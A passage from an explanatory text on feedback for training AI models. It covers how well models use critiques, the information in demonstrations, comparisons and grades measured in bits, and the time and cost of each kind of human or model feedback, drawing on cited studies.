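All these methods assume that the model can understand a comment and act on it, which early models often couldn't do. In both studies by Scheurer and colleagues, models had to remove up to three named words from a sentence without changing anything else. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time. A version with about 7 billion parameters did so less than 10% of the time.

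Much stronger models can still fail to use good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback from a critic that had the correct answer but wasn't allowed to reveal it. Accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off below what the feedback should have made possible. On four of the tasks, the researchers classified the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong. In 63% to 100% of those problems, depending on the task and version, the model had failed to act on clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to an option they had already been told was wrong.

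Newer models do better, at least on simpler faults. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted a single error into good answers to difficult questions, for example by swapping a cause and its effect. They then asked two models to improve the answers and varied what they told each model. The table shows how often the revision fixed the error.

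| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That there was an error | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the error was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The stronger model found most of the errors on its own, so comments helped it less. The weaker model gained much more, but it still failed to fix about a third of the errors when told what they were. For a model like the weaker one, a critique that includes the correction is considerably more useful than one that only describes the fault.

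Developers also need to recognise a successful revision. When only the revision Gemini made with feedback had fixed the error, an AI judge preferred it just 54.6% of the time. The same judge almost always preferred the original answer to the corrupted one when they differed only in the inserted error. Revisions differ in many other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge gave too much weight to style. A developer who relies on such a judge to choose training targets or label pairs may teach the model to prefer the version that is still wrong.

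The critique may be wrong. Bai and colleagues found that their model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions were generally less harmful anyway. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the critic had the correct answer but still gave faulty or unclear feedback in up to 31% of the cases that stayed unsolved. A user's comment may also be right for that user but not for others. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model can still give other users recipes that aren't vegan. In the real conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined, a model classified only 47.9% of the critical comments as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

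Finally, a revision may fix only the fault the critic named, or fail to fix even that. The annotators in the 2023 summary study named one fault each, and the chosen revisions fixed it 57.4% of the time. Summaries that people wrote from scratch avoided the same fault 74% of the time, although their writers weren't responding to the comment. A model trained on a revision also learns any faults that remain in it, as it does when it copies an edit.

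There is less evidence about faults that the critique doesn't mention. In Constitutional AI, each round of revision improved the answers' harmlessness scores but lowered their helpfulness scores. Some of that loss is unavoidable when the user has asked for something harmful, so it is only indirect evidence that revisers neglect whatever the critique leaves out. Choosing a new principle for each round may let later critiques catch different faults. However, the first revision removed most of the harmful content, and a longer list of principles made the revisions more varied but did not improve their harmlessness scores.

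## How much does each kind of feedback tell the learner?

A correction seems to contain more information than a score because it includes an answer. How much more depends on what the learner already knows and what it still needs to find out. One way to measure the difference is with information theory, which treats information as a reduction in uncertainty.

### Eight possible replies

Suppose a model could send any of eight replies to a request. The overseer has a ranking of them in mind, and as far as the learner knows, every ranking is equally likely. The learner's uncertainty is

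H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possibilities and p is the probability of each. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Any of the eight replies could be the best, so the uncertainty about which one it is comes to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. There are 40,320 possible rankings, so the uncertainty about the whole ranking is 15.3 bits. The information in a piece of feedback is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it.

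If the overseer names the best reply, the learner gains all 3 bits of information about which reply is best. Naming the best reply is the closest thing to a demonstration in this example.

The overseer could instead pick one of the eight replies at random and mark it "best" or "not best". One time in eight the mark is "best", which identifies the best reply and gives the learner 3 bits. Otherwise seven candidates remain, and the learner gains only log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits.

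Finally, the overseer could compare two replies, A and B, and prefer A. This gives 1 bit about the ranking, because half of the possible rankings put A above B. It gives only 0.25 bits about which reply is best. B is ruled out and A's chance of being best rises from 1/8 to 1/4, but the other six replies stay at 1/8 each, so the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2.75.

| Feedback | Bits about which reply is best | Bits about the whole ranking |
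|---|---|---|
| Name the best reply | 3 | 3 |
| Mark a random reply "best" or "not best" | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Compare two random replies | 0.25 | 1 |
| Give a random reply's place, from 1st to 8th | 0.54 | 3 |
| Rank all eight | 3 | 15.3 |

Comparisons tell the learner more when the overseer chooses the pairs well. In a knockout tournament among eight replies, each of the four first-round comparisons gives 0.25 bits about which reply is best, each of the two semi-finals gives 0.5, and the final gives 1. The tournament finds the best reply in seven comparisons. Sorting all eight can take 16 or more, because there are 40,320 possible rankings and 15 two-way comparisons can distinguish only 32,768.

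### What naming the best leaves out

After the overseer names the best of the eight replies, the other seven could still be in any of 5,040 orders. That leaves 12.3 of the original 15.3 bits of uncertainty about the ranking. The overseer's choice also doesn't show how much worse the other seven are.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. The best action is to delete temporary files, asking the user what to delete is almost as good, and deleting the user's photos is a disaster. An overseer who only demonstrates the best action gives the learner no reason to prefer asking over deleting the photos. This matters only when the computer has no temporary files, but then the agent might delete the photos.

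Scores for all eight replies would give the learner both their order and the distances between them, while perfectly consistent comparisons give only the order. Comparisons from an inconsistent overseer can also reveal distances, because under the Bradley-Terry model, the more often the overseer prefers reply A to reply B, the further A's score is above B's.

The price of inconsistency is that each answer contains less information. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write the information in an answer as

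H(answer) − average H(answer | true preferences)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the overseer will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the overseer's preferences exactly. If the learner knows that two replies are 1 point apart but not which is better, a comparison gives it only 0.16 bits. If they are 3 points apart, the comparison gives about 0.7 bits.

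A good question is therefore hard for the learner to predict but easy for the overseer to answer. An older method of choosing comparisons for robots considered only how unpredictable the answer was. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under that method, two identical movements made an ideal question because nobody could predict which one the person would choose. Under their own formula, the two terms cancel and the question has a value of zero. People who tried both methods found the new method's questions easier.

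### Feedback as a choice

In the example, the learner knows exactly which replies the overseer was choosing among. An overseer who writes a demonstration or pushes a robot's arm doesn't supply such a list. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that the learner should imagine one. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, with better options more likely:

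P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the overseer's choice, r is the reward the overseer has in mind, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β measures how reliably the overseer picks good options. At 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the best. The function ψ translates each option into behaviour, because an option such as a push on a robot's arm has no reward of its own and must be judged by the path the arm then follows.

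For a comparison, the set contains the two behaviours the overseer saw, y₁ and y₂. The probability of choosing y₁ is

exp(β × r(y₁)) / [exp(β × r(y₁)) + exp(β × r(y₂))]

which is the Bradley-Terry formula when β is 1. For a demonstration y, it is

exp(β × r(y)) / Σ exp(β × r(y′))

where y′ runs over everything the overseer could have demonstrated. For a correction, suppose a robot is following a path y₀ and a person gives it a push e. The probability of that push is

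exp(β × r(y₀ + A⁻¹e)) / Σ exp(β × r(y₀ + A⁻¹e′))

where e′ runs over all the pushes the person could have given, and the matrix A⁻¹ spreads a push smoothly along the rest of the path.

The three formulas differ mainly in the sum in the denominator, which largely determines how strong the evidence is. If a reply is 3 points better than every alternative and β is 1, an overseer who cares about the difference would choose it 95% of the time from a set of two and 74% of the time from a set of eight. An overseer who doesn't care would choose it 50% and 12.5% of the time. The choice is therefore 1.9 times as likely to be made by an overseer who cares as by one who doesn't when there are two options, and 5.9 times as likely when there are eight.

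The formula also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice. Switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. Jeon and colleagues interpret praise and punishment as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do, because earlier experiments found that people grade relative to their expectations. A learner that ignores these expectations might conclude from lower scores that its work had got worse, when the overseer had come to expect more.

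The choice of one kind of feedback over another can itself be informative. In one of Jeon and colleagues' simulations, a robot heads for a goal near some lava, and a person can either correct its path or switch it off. When every available correction leads through lava, the person switches the robot off. A robot that takes the rejected corrections into account becomes more confident that lava is bad. But when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, robots that assumed the choice was deliberate learned the wrong rewards.

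### When the learner imagines the wrong choices

Suppose the overseer reads only three of the eight replies and names the best of those. The chosen reply has a 3 in 8 chance of being the best of all eight, so the learner gains 0.59 bits. A learner designed on the assumption that the overseer read all eight would count this as 3 bits and treat the chosen reply as certainly the best. It would also mark down the five unread replies, at least one of which is probably better than the reply it will now copy.

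Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a robot watching someone buy peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. The robot assumes the shopper saw both, and concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

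Freedman and colleagues measured how much worse a robot does when it is wrong about which options a person could choose from. They simulated people demonstrating routes across small grids containing lava, with each person choosing the best route from a limited set. The robot inferred the person's preferences twice, once knowing the true set and once assuming a different one. The researchers then compared how well the robot did in each case under the person's real preferences.

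In most cases the wrong assumption didn't change the outcome, and some errors cancelled out on average. When the best route was in both sets, assuming too few options did a little harm and assuming too many did an equal amount of good. The errors caused a net loss when the best route was only in the robot's set. The average loss was 0.23 if that set also included all of the person's options, but 2.06 if it left some out, with a worst single case of 24.7.

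Those large losses occurred when the person's choice was the worst route on the robot's list. One simulated person had only two routes available, both poor, and took the slightly better one. The robot's list contained shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted a long route through as much lava as possible.

The researchers suggest that a learner should assume too many options rather than too few. The experiments used toy grids with mostly random sets of options, so the sizes of the losses mean little elsewhere. The mistake is easy to make with text, for instance by treating whatever a hurried user left unedited as something they chose to keep.

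### Bits per attempt and bits per token

Thinking Machines argues that in reinforcement learning, a model learns a fixed number of bits from each attempt, however long the attempt is. In distillation, where a teacher model supplies a signal for every token, the number of bits grows with the length. By this argument, a worked solution of 5,000 tokens would give the learner thousands of times as much information as a pass or fail grade.

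A pass/fail result gives at most 1 bit of information on average, and a mark out of ten gives at most 3.3. The actual amount depends on how often the model passes. If it passes half the time, each result gives 1 bit. If it passes 5% of the time, the average is 0.29 bits, because a pass gives 4.3 bits and a fail gives only 0.07. If it always fails, the results give no information, which is why reinforcement learning stalls on problems the model never solves.

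A successful attempt can become a training target with thousands of tokens, but this doesn't avoid the limit, because the model wrote those tokens and the only new information is that they passed.

A token in a demonstration gives the learner at most −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the probability the learner assigned to it, so tokens the learner expected add little. In a 200-token solution where the learner assigned 199 tokens a probability of 0.99 each and the other a probability of 0.01, the 199 expected tokens contribute at most 2.9 bits in total, and the unexpected one at most 6.6.

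Some of that surprise has nothing to do with the task. If the overseer could just as well have written "so" as "therefore", the learner learns nothing useful from the choice. The second term in Bıyık and colleagues' formula measures this part of the surprise, which would remain even for someone who knew exactly what the overseer wanted. Counting every token as information about the task overstates how much the learner gains, as does counting a comparison as a full bit about which reply is best.

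Thinking Machines tested its claim by training a model on maths problems with reinforcement learning, then using the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched that result in fewer than 10 training steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. The company estimates that this took 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less computation. These reductions are large, but far smaller than the ratio of tokens to attempts. The comparison also favours distillation, because reinforcement learning had to discover the method that the copy only had to learn. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation on this search.

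In another test, the company trained the copy on 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem. The copy roughly matched its teacher on a separate set of competition problems. If one problem is enough, the teacher's signals on thousands of others must largely repeat each other.

### How much the tokens overlap

Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) measured this repetition in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*. They had a student model with 1.5 billion parameters write 64 attempts at one maths problem. They then trained copies of the student on a teacher's ratings of the first 128, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 7,168 tokens of each attempt, using the same attempts every time. Rating more tokens improved accuracy on two sets of competition problems at first, but ratings beyond the first 1,024 tokens added very little.

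Later tokens might simply be less useful, perhaps because the attempts had already gone wrong by then. To check, the researchers took the attempts with at least 4,096 tokens and divided those 4,096 tokens into four blocks of 1,024. They trained a separate copy of the student on each block and measured how much of the gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities each copy closed on all four blocks.

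| Trained on | Gap closed on block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Accuracy on competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.7% | 63.9% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 56.5% |
| Block 2 | 66.8% | 92.2% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Block 3 | 60.5% | 70.4% | 92.0% | 65.8% | 55.4% |
| Block 4 | 54.2% | 66.1% | 67.2% | 91.7% | 52.6% |

The teacher's late ratings were still informative, because the student could learn almost as well from the last block as from the first. But training on any one block also closed 46% to 70% of the gap on blocks the student hadn't trained on, so much of the information in the ratings was the same from block to block.

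Yao and colleagues used this finding to train with fewer resources. Their method cuts off each batch of attempts at a random length, usually a short one. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, it did slightly better on maths with about 45% of the resources per update, and stayed competitive on coding with about 60%.

These experiments used a teacher's ratings of the student's own tokens, and the block test used a single problem. The student and teacher were the same size, so the student may have mostly learned general habits of reasoning, which appear throughout a solution. The parts of a written demonstration that contains new facts would probably overlap less, since learning 50 chemical names, for example, doesn't help anyone guess the 51st.

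Still, the results show why bits per token are a poor guide to the value of a demonstration. A pass/fail score carries at most 1 bit, while a demonstration can carry much more. But the learner may be able to use far less than that maximum, and the usable amount doesn't grow in proportion to the demonstration's length.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

If a demonstration gives the learner a lot of information about the best behaviour and little about other behaviour, an overseer with time for only a few pieces of feedback should start with demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a small grid. The learner keeps every reward function that fits the feedback so far, and the paper measures how much of the space of possible reward functions is left.

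When the learner received five pieces of feedback of a single type, demonstrations left the least uncertainty about the reward function. Each demonstration shows that a route is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, so it rules out many reward functions. A comparison rules out only those that rank one pair of routes the other way.

With unlimited feedback, the order changed, and comparisons became the most informative, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Enough comparisons can rank all the routes, including the bad ones, but perfect demonstrations never show which of two bad routes is worse. Likewise, naming the best of eight replies gives 3 bits, and naming it again adds nothing. On this grid, comparisons had roughly caught up with demonstrations after 15 to 20 queries.

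With a small budget, corrections did worse than might be expected because the researchers' model treats each one as a single comparison, showing only that the new route is better than the old one. Jeon and colleagues' formula treats a correction as the best of all the pushes the person could have given, so a single correction rules out much more. Which description fits depends on how thorough the overseer is.

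Bıyık and colleagues estimated how many comparisons a demonstration can replace. In three simulated tasks, they gave a learner one demonstration and then 10 comparisons made by a simulated person. Without the demonstration, the learner needed 30 comparisons to do as well at driving, 35 at landing a spacecraft and 20 at moving a robot arm. The demonstration was therefore worth 10 to 25 comparisons.

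More demonstrations didn't always help. Using three instead of one gave better results for the spacecraft, helped with driving only at the start, and made the robot arm learn more slowly. The researchers blame the quality of the demonstrations, because good ones are harder to produce for the arm. Poor demonstrations make the learner confident in the wrong preferences, which later comparisons have to correct.

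They also offer a proof that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it, whereas the learner chooses which pair to ask about in a comparison and can choose better when it already knows something. The argument is convincing for the next question but weaker for a long series, since picking the most informative question each time doesn't guarantee the most informative series. In simulations with 15 comparisons and one demonstration, putting the demonstration first gave consistently but only slightly better results. Leaving it out worsened the results much more than putting it later did.

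Jeon and colleagues found the same order without building it into their program. At each step, the program selected the kind of feedback expected to rule out the most reward functions, which was demonstrations early on and comparisons later. Using both left less uncertainty about the reward function than demonstrations alone, and reduced that uncertainty in fewer steps than comparisons alone.

Bıyık and colleagues had 15 participants train a physical robot arm in two ways, either with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants thought the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred training it that way. Many had found the arm hard to steer. Some of the robots trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid an obstacle so strongly that, when it stood closer than before, they didn't reach for the goal at all. The demonstrations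 hadn't shown how to weigh avoiding the obstacle against reaching the goal, which comparisons can show.

Language model training usually follows the same order, with demonstrations first and preference labels second. These experiments offer one reason why this order works, but they all use simple rewards with a few features, and a language model's first demonstrations also have to teach it what an answer looks like.

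### Combining several kinds of feedback

A learner can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities under each possible reward function and keeping the reward functions that best explain all the feedback. This assumes that each piece of feedback is independent, which is often not the case. An edit can serve as a target, a preference and a score, but all three come from one decision by one user, so a learner that treats them as independent will be overconfident.

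Metz and colleagues tested combinations on a larger scale, simulating six kinds of feedback in ten environments, mostly walking robots and driving tasks. The six kinds were ratings out of ten, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good certain kinds of situation are, and comparisons between such descriptions. They trained a reward model on each kind, usually with 10,000 examples, then used each reward model to train an agent.

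Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. The simulation gave descriptions an advantage by calculating each one from the true average reward of a group of similar situations, which people couldn't easily do. Descriptions also held up best when the researchers added errors, while reward models based on ratings and comparisons got worse more quickly.

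The reward models trained on demonstrations and corrections agreed least with the true reward. Even so, some of them produced good agents, and a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with a reward model that matched the true reward poorly. Evidently, an agent can do well even if its reward model doesn't rank every behavior correctly, as long as the model leads it towards the best ones.

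Combining all six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. Averaging the six reward models' predictions matched the best single kind for one walking robot, HalfCheetah. For another, Walker2d, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to uncertain predictions didn't reliably fix this. In preliminary tests, a few well-chosen kinds worked better together than all six. Averaging gives a bad reward model as much weight as a good one, so these results are better evidence about the method than about how much the six kinds could offer together.

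The situations in which overseers give feedback may matter more than the mix of feedback types. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the learner uncertain about the reward, because some preferences never become relevant there. For example, feedback given to a robot in rooms without stairs can't teach it how its owner feels about stairs.

They then created 50 grids for each of two tasks, set aside 10 for testing, and compared two ways of allocating the same amount of feedback. The first distributed it at random. The second picked the grids that would reveal the most about the reward, then picked the most useful feedback within them. With the second method, the learner had little or no loss on the test grids, whichever kind of feedback it used, so adding another kind to demonstrations could improve almost nothing.

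With random selection, the kind of feedback mattered more, though not always as the theory predicts. In the task with lava, emergency stops worked better than comparisons, even though comparisons can reveal far more in the long run. The simulated overseer pressed the stop button just before the robot entered the lava, so the stops showed that the robot should avoid lava, which was the most important thing to learn. Two routes picked at random seldom differed in how much lava they crossed, so most comparisons reflected other differences between the routes.

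## What does each kind of feedback cost?

Naming the best of eight replies gives a learner more than five times as much information about which is best as marking one chosen at random. But if it takes ten times as long, it provides less information per minute. Some feedback also takes skill that few people have, some requires an overseer to keep watching or to interrupt other work, and all of it takes computing to turn into training.

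### Correcting a translation or marking its mistakes

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, compared corrections with a detailed kind of grade, in which people mark the wrong words in a translation. Ten native German speakers, most of them students of translation, worked on a model's German translations of English TED talks. Each person corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for a further 100.

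Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors and required 42 more clicks and keystrokes. When the ten annotators could choose, they marked 62% of the time. They tended to correct when a word was missing or in the wrong place, because marks couldn't show those errors. Six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting, even though everyone received the same €100 and marking therefore paid more per hour.

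The researchers then trained copies of the translation model on about 1,000 sentences with each kind of feedback. With corrections, the model learned to reproduce the corrected sentence. With marks, it trained on its own translation, with a weight of 0.5 on each word the annotator had accepted and −0.5 on each word they had marked. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

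| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9 |
| All the corrections | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 24.1 |
| All the marks | 24.6 |
| All the marks, with a weight of 0 on wrong words and 1 on the rest | 24.4 |
| Marks on random words | 24.1 |
| One score per sentence, calculated from the marks | 24.5 |

Making a fifth of the corrections took about as much work as making all of the marks, and for that amount of work marking did better, by 24.6 to 24.1. Kreutzer and colleagues also trained on samples of different sizes and found that marking became more efficient than correcting beyond about 5.5 hours of labour. That figure is approximate because it comes from two training runs and the results for marks varied a good deal.

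Corrections may still have had a small advantage that didn't show in the BLEU scores. Three bilingual raters judged 49% of the translations from the model trained on corrections to be better than the original model's, compared with 43% for the model trained on marks. Marks on individual words give more detail than one score for a whole sentence, so the study doesn't show how well a pass or fail would have worked. A single score per sentence raised BLEU nearly as much, but the researchers calculated it from the marks, so it took just as much work to collect.

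Annotators were more consistent when they corrected sentences than when they marked errors. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.54 for how much of each sentence they corrected and 0.20 for how much they marked. But they made unnecessary changes when correcting, and left only 0.3% of sentences alone, compared with 26% when marking. They also missed some errors, especially those that didn't make the sentence read badly. For example, the model had changed the name of a program from "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the annotators didn't correct it.

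The translation model was a small neural network that predates today's large language models. A current model makes fewer mistakes, so an overseer would spend a smaller share of the time fixing them after reading the output, and the five-to-one ratio would probably shrink.

### Information per minute

The same ratio gives a rough estimate of how long the information takes to collect in the eight-reply example, where naming the best reply gave 3 bits and marking a random one gave 0.54. Suppose a mark takes 10 seconds and naming the best takes 50. Marks then provide 3.2 bits a minute and naming the best provides 3.6. Marking would provide more bits a minute if naming the best took more than about 5.5 times as long.

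Which kind of feedback gives more information per minute depends on what the learner already knows. Suppose it gives one of eight replies a 50% chance of being the best and splits the rest evenly among the other seven. Marking that reply gives 1 bit, or 6 bits a minute. Naming the best reply resolves all 2.4 bits of the learner's uncertainty, but takes longer and so gives only 2.9 bits a minute. If there are instead 1,000 equally likely replies, naming the best gives about 12 bits a minute and marking a random one gives less than 0.1. Corrections are therefore more efficient when the learner has little idea what to do, and marks are more efficient when it is often right.

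### Reading, writing and explaining

In a newer and larger comparison, *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) analysed feedback from 136 people (median age 20) who checked one-sentence descriptions of up to 100 short video clips in half an hour. Each person used one of four methods throughout, either answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, correcting them, or writing free text. Yes-or-no answers were the fastest, followed by marks. Corrections and free text took longest, with no reliable difference between them.

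People gave feedback faster with practice, but its quality dropped in the last quarter of the session. Free text had been the most informative, but by the end it scored below both marks and corrections. The most demanding kind of feedback may therefore get worse in a long session even as it gets quicker to collect.

The researchers then trained two video models to judge whether a description was accurate, using each kind of feedback.

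| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Marked errors | 80% | 57% |
| Corrections | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

The test favored yes-or-no answers, which appear very useful here for the effort they take. The prompt contained the person's feedback on the description, so a "no" nearly revealed the answer. The test set also had only ten clips.

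In both studies the texts were single sentences. With longer outputs, reading can take so much of the time that giving more detailed feedback adds little. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked people to compare long answers based on a source document. Choosing the better of two answers took 419 seconds on average. When people also highlighted what they liked and disliked and ticked boxes to say why, the task took 455 seconds, or 9% longer.

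A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, at negligible cost, and each rewrite produced a new preference pair. In human evaluations, the model trained on these pairs had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for one trained only on people's choices between answers. That gap corresponds to a win rate of about 73%, with a margin of error from just over 50% to about 81%.

Explanations take much longer when people give them separately. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took just under a minute to judge each item, then another 275 to 308 seconds to explain their reasoning aloud. The format of even a simple grade also affects how long it takes. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds per item to compare paintings and 27.3 to rate them. But a comparison contains less information than a rating, and with ten comparisons per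 painting, comparing took only 21% less total time than rating.

Corrections take less time as the model improves. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes nine rounds of correcting a program that analyses the grammar of medieval Latin, with the program retrained along the way. The time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50, and the share of words that needed correcting fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%. Some of the gain probably came from practice. Starting from a machine's output can also save less time than this. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling videos took 146 seconds when they started from a machine's labels and 190 when they started from nothing, a saving of 23%.

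### When checking is cheaper than doing

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared how long it takes to do a task with how long it takes to judge the result, using 220 tasks, such as drafting legal documents and building spreadsheets, from 44 occupations. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. At median US wages, that comes to $361 and $86. The true costs are probably higher, because the experts were unusually experienced.

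A review saves time overall only if the model's work is often good enough to use. If the expert redoes the task whenever it isn't, the expected time is

m + v + (1 − w) × h

where m is the model's working time, v is the review time, w is the chance that the model's work is good enough, and h is the time the expert needs to do the task. Since m was only a few minutes, reviewing pays when w is above roughly v/h, or 27%. GPT-4o's work beat the human expert's 12.5% of the time, so reviewing it first made the expert slower, at 0.87 times the normal speed. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, which made the expert 1.12 times as fast.

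These estimates understate the time models can save, because they assume that the expert starts from scratch whenever the model's work isn't better than a human's. Much of GPT-5's losing work was usable, and an expert who corrected only the faulty parts would save more time. Newer models also win more often, though this doesn't shorten the review. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that with 109 minutes of review per task, even a perfect model could make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast.

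For some tasks, checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it. To confirm that a summary leaves out nothing important, an overseer has to read the whole document, which is much of the work of writing the summary. Checking code can also take nearly as long as writing it when the person already knows the codebase well. Lijo reanalysed a study by the research organisation METR, in which experienced developers worked on 246 real programming tasks. The developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, or 24% longer under a different way of averaging. That time includes writing prompts and waiting as well as checking.

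Lijo also works out how long an overseer should spend checking. Suppose that if a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The overseer should then check for

κ × log(q / q₀) minutes, with q₀ = κ / (c − r)

where q is the share of drafts that contain an error, c is the time lost if an error gets through, and r is the time it takes to repair one. If q is below q₀, checking costs more than it saves.

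For example, suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and causes a loss equivalent to 600 minutes if nobody catches it. The threshold q₀ is then 0.85%. An overseer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft from a model that errs 10% of the time, and under a minute if the model errs 1% of the time. But to be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 0.85%, and so that it no longer needs checking, an overseer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

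### Skill, effort and attention

Some people can grade behaviour that they can't demonstrate at all. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of people with paralysis who use a robotic exoskeleton for their legs. They can't show it how to walk, but they can say which of two gaits they prefer.

Demonstrations can also be tiring for people who are able to give them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered preference questions about a robot's movements rated the physical demand at 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire. People in an earlier study, who had moved a robot's arm by hand, rated it at 31.7. Comparing the two studies, the researchers found no evidence that the questions took more mental effort. Labelling a robot's actions afterwards, as the original DAgger algorithm requires, avoids the physical work, but *RoboCopilot* (2025) notes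 that it is hard to do accurately.

A person who takes over only when the robot goes wrong spends most of their time watching. If the robot works for an hour, the person spends 60 minutes, however few mistakes it makes. If the robot instead asks for help six times, and each request takes a minute to understand and a minute to deal with, the person spends 12 minutes. With 30 requests, the person spends 60 minutes, so this saves no time over watching throughout.

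The robot therefore has to ask for help at the right moments. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, which asks when a situation is unfamiliar or when the robot estimates that it is likely to fail. A developer sets thresholds that control how often it asks. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* shows that fixed thresholds on uncertainty can waste a person's time. In a driving simulator, a program using such a threshold failed to ask for help when the car in front turned suddenly, then asked on a bend it could already handle.

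The paper's method learns to predict when the person would step in. The training target is −1 for the person's actions and +1 for robot actions that differ too much from what the person did in the same state. The robot asks for help when the predicted value is high. This was a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the human effort spent on takeovers and the speed of learning.

Another way to save labour is to automate most of the corrections. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a single human demonstration to set up an assistant program, which then supplied most of the training data. The person stepped in only when the robot was close to failing. The robots performed about as well as those trained with standard methods, and people reported a lower workload.

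### Choosing feedback by its cost

A learner that can estimate both the value and the cost of each kind of feedback can choose what to ask for. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, built a system that finds the most informative question of each kind and then picks the kind with the highest value of

expected information gain / log(cost)

The assigned costs are 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference label and 5 for a yes-or-no grade. The system weighs information against the logarithm of cost, which reduces the effect of these differences. A demonstration costs four times as much as a yes-or-no grade, but the system will choose it if it offers 1.9 times as much information.

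When the researchers ignored costs, the system usually requested one demonstration and then preferences. In a task without demonstrations, it requested 14 to 18 corrections before switching to preferences. When they included costs, it requested many more yes-or-no grades, sometimes from the start. Averaged over all the tasks, it learned more for a given cost than methods that used one kind of feedback or a fixed order. These results support the approach, but they don't show what real feedback should cost, because the teachers were simulated and the costs were only examples.

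Developers of language models face a simpler version of this choice when they divide a budget between demonstrations and grades. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) tested budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. It found that putting most of the budget into preference labels was cost-effective, but that spending even less than 10% on demonstrations worked much better than spending nothing on them.

The exact split of the budget between demonstrations and grades may not matter much. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) found that a wide range of splits came within 2% to 10% of the best result, even when demonstrations and grades had different prices. The range was wider for larger models. A good split for a small model usually worked for a large one, so a developer can save money by finding a reasonable split on a small model.

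### When the overseer is a model

In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, GPT-5 produced each piece of work for about 76 cents, so an expert's $86 review cost over 100 times as much as the work. Reinforcement learning widens this gap because it needs so many grades. At that price, the roughly 100,000 assessments in Ye and Benton's full-grading experiment would have cost $8.6 million from human experts, and a twentieth as many would still have cost $430,000. A short story takes far less than 109 minutes to judge, but legal or engineering work might not.

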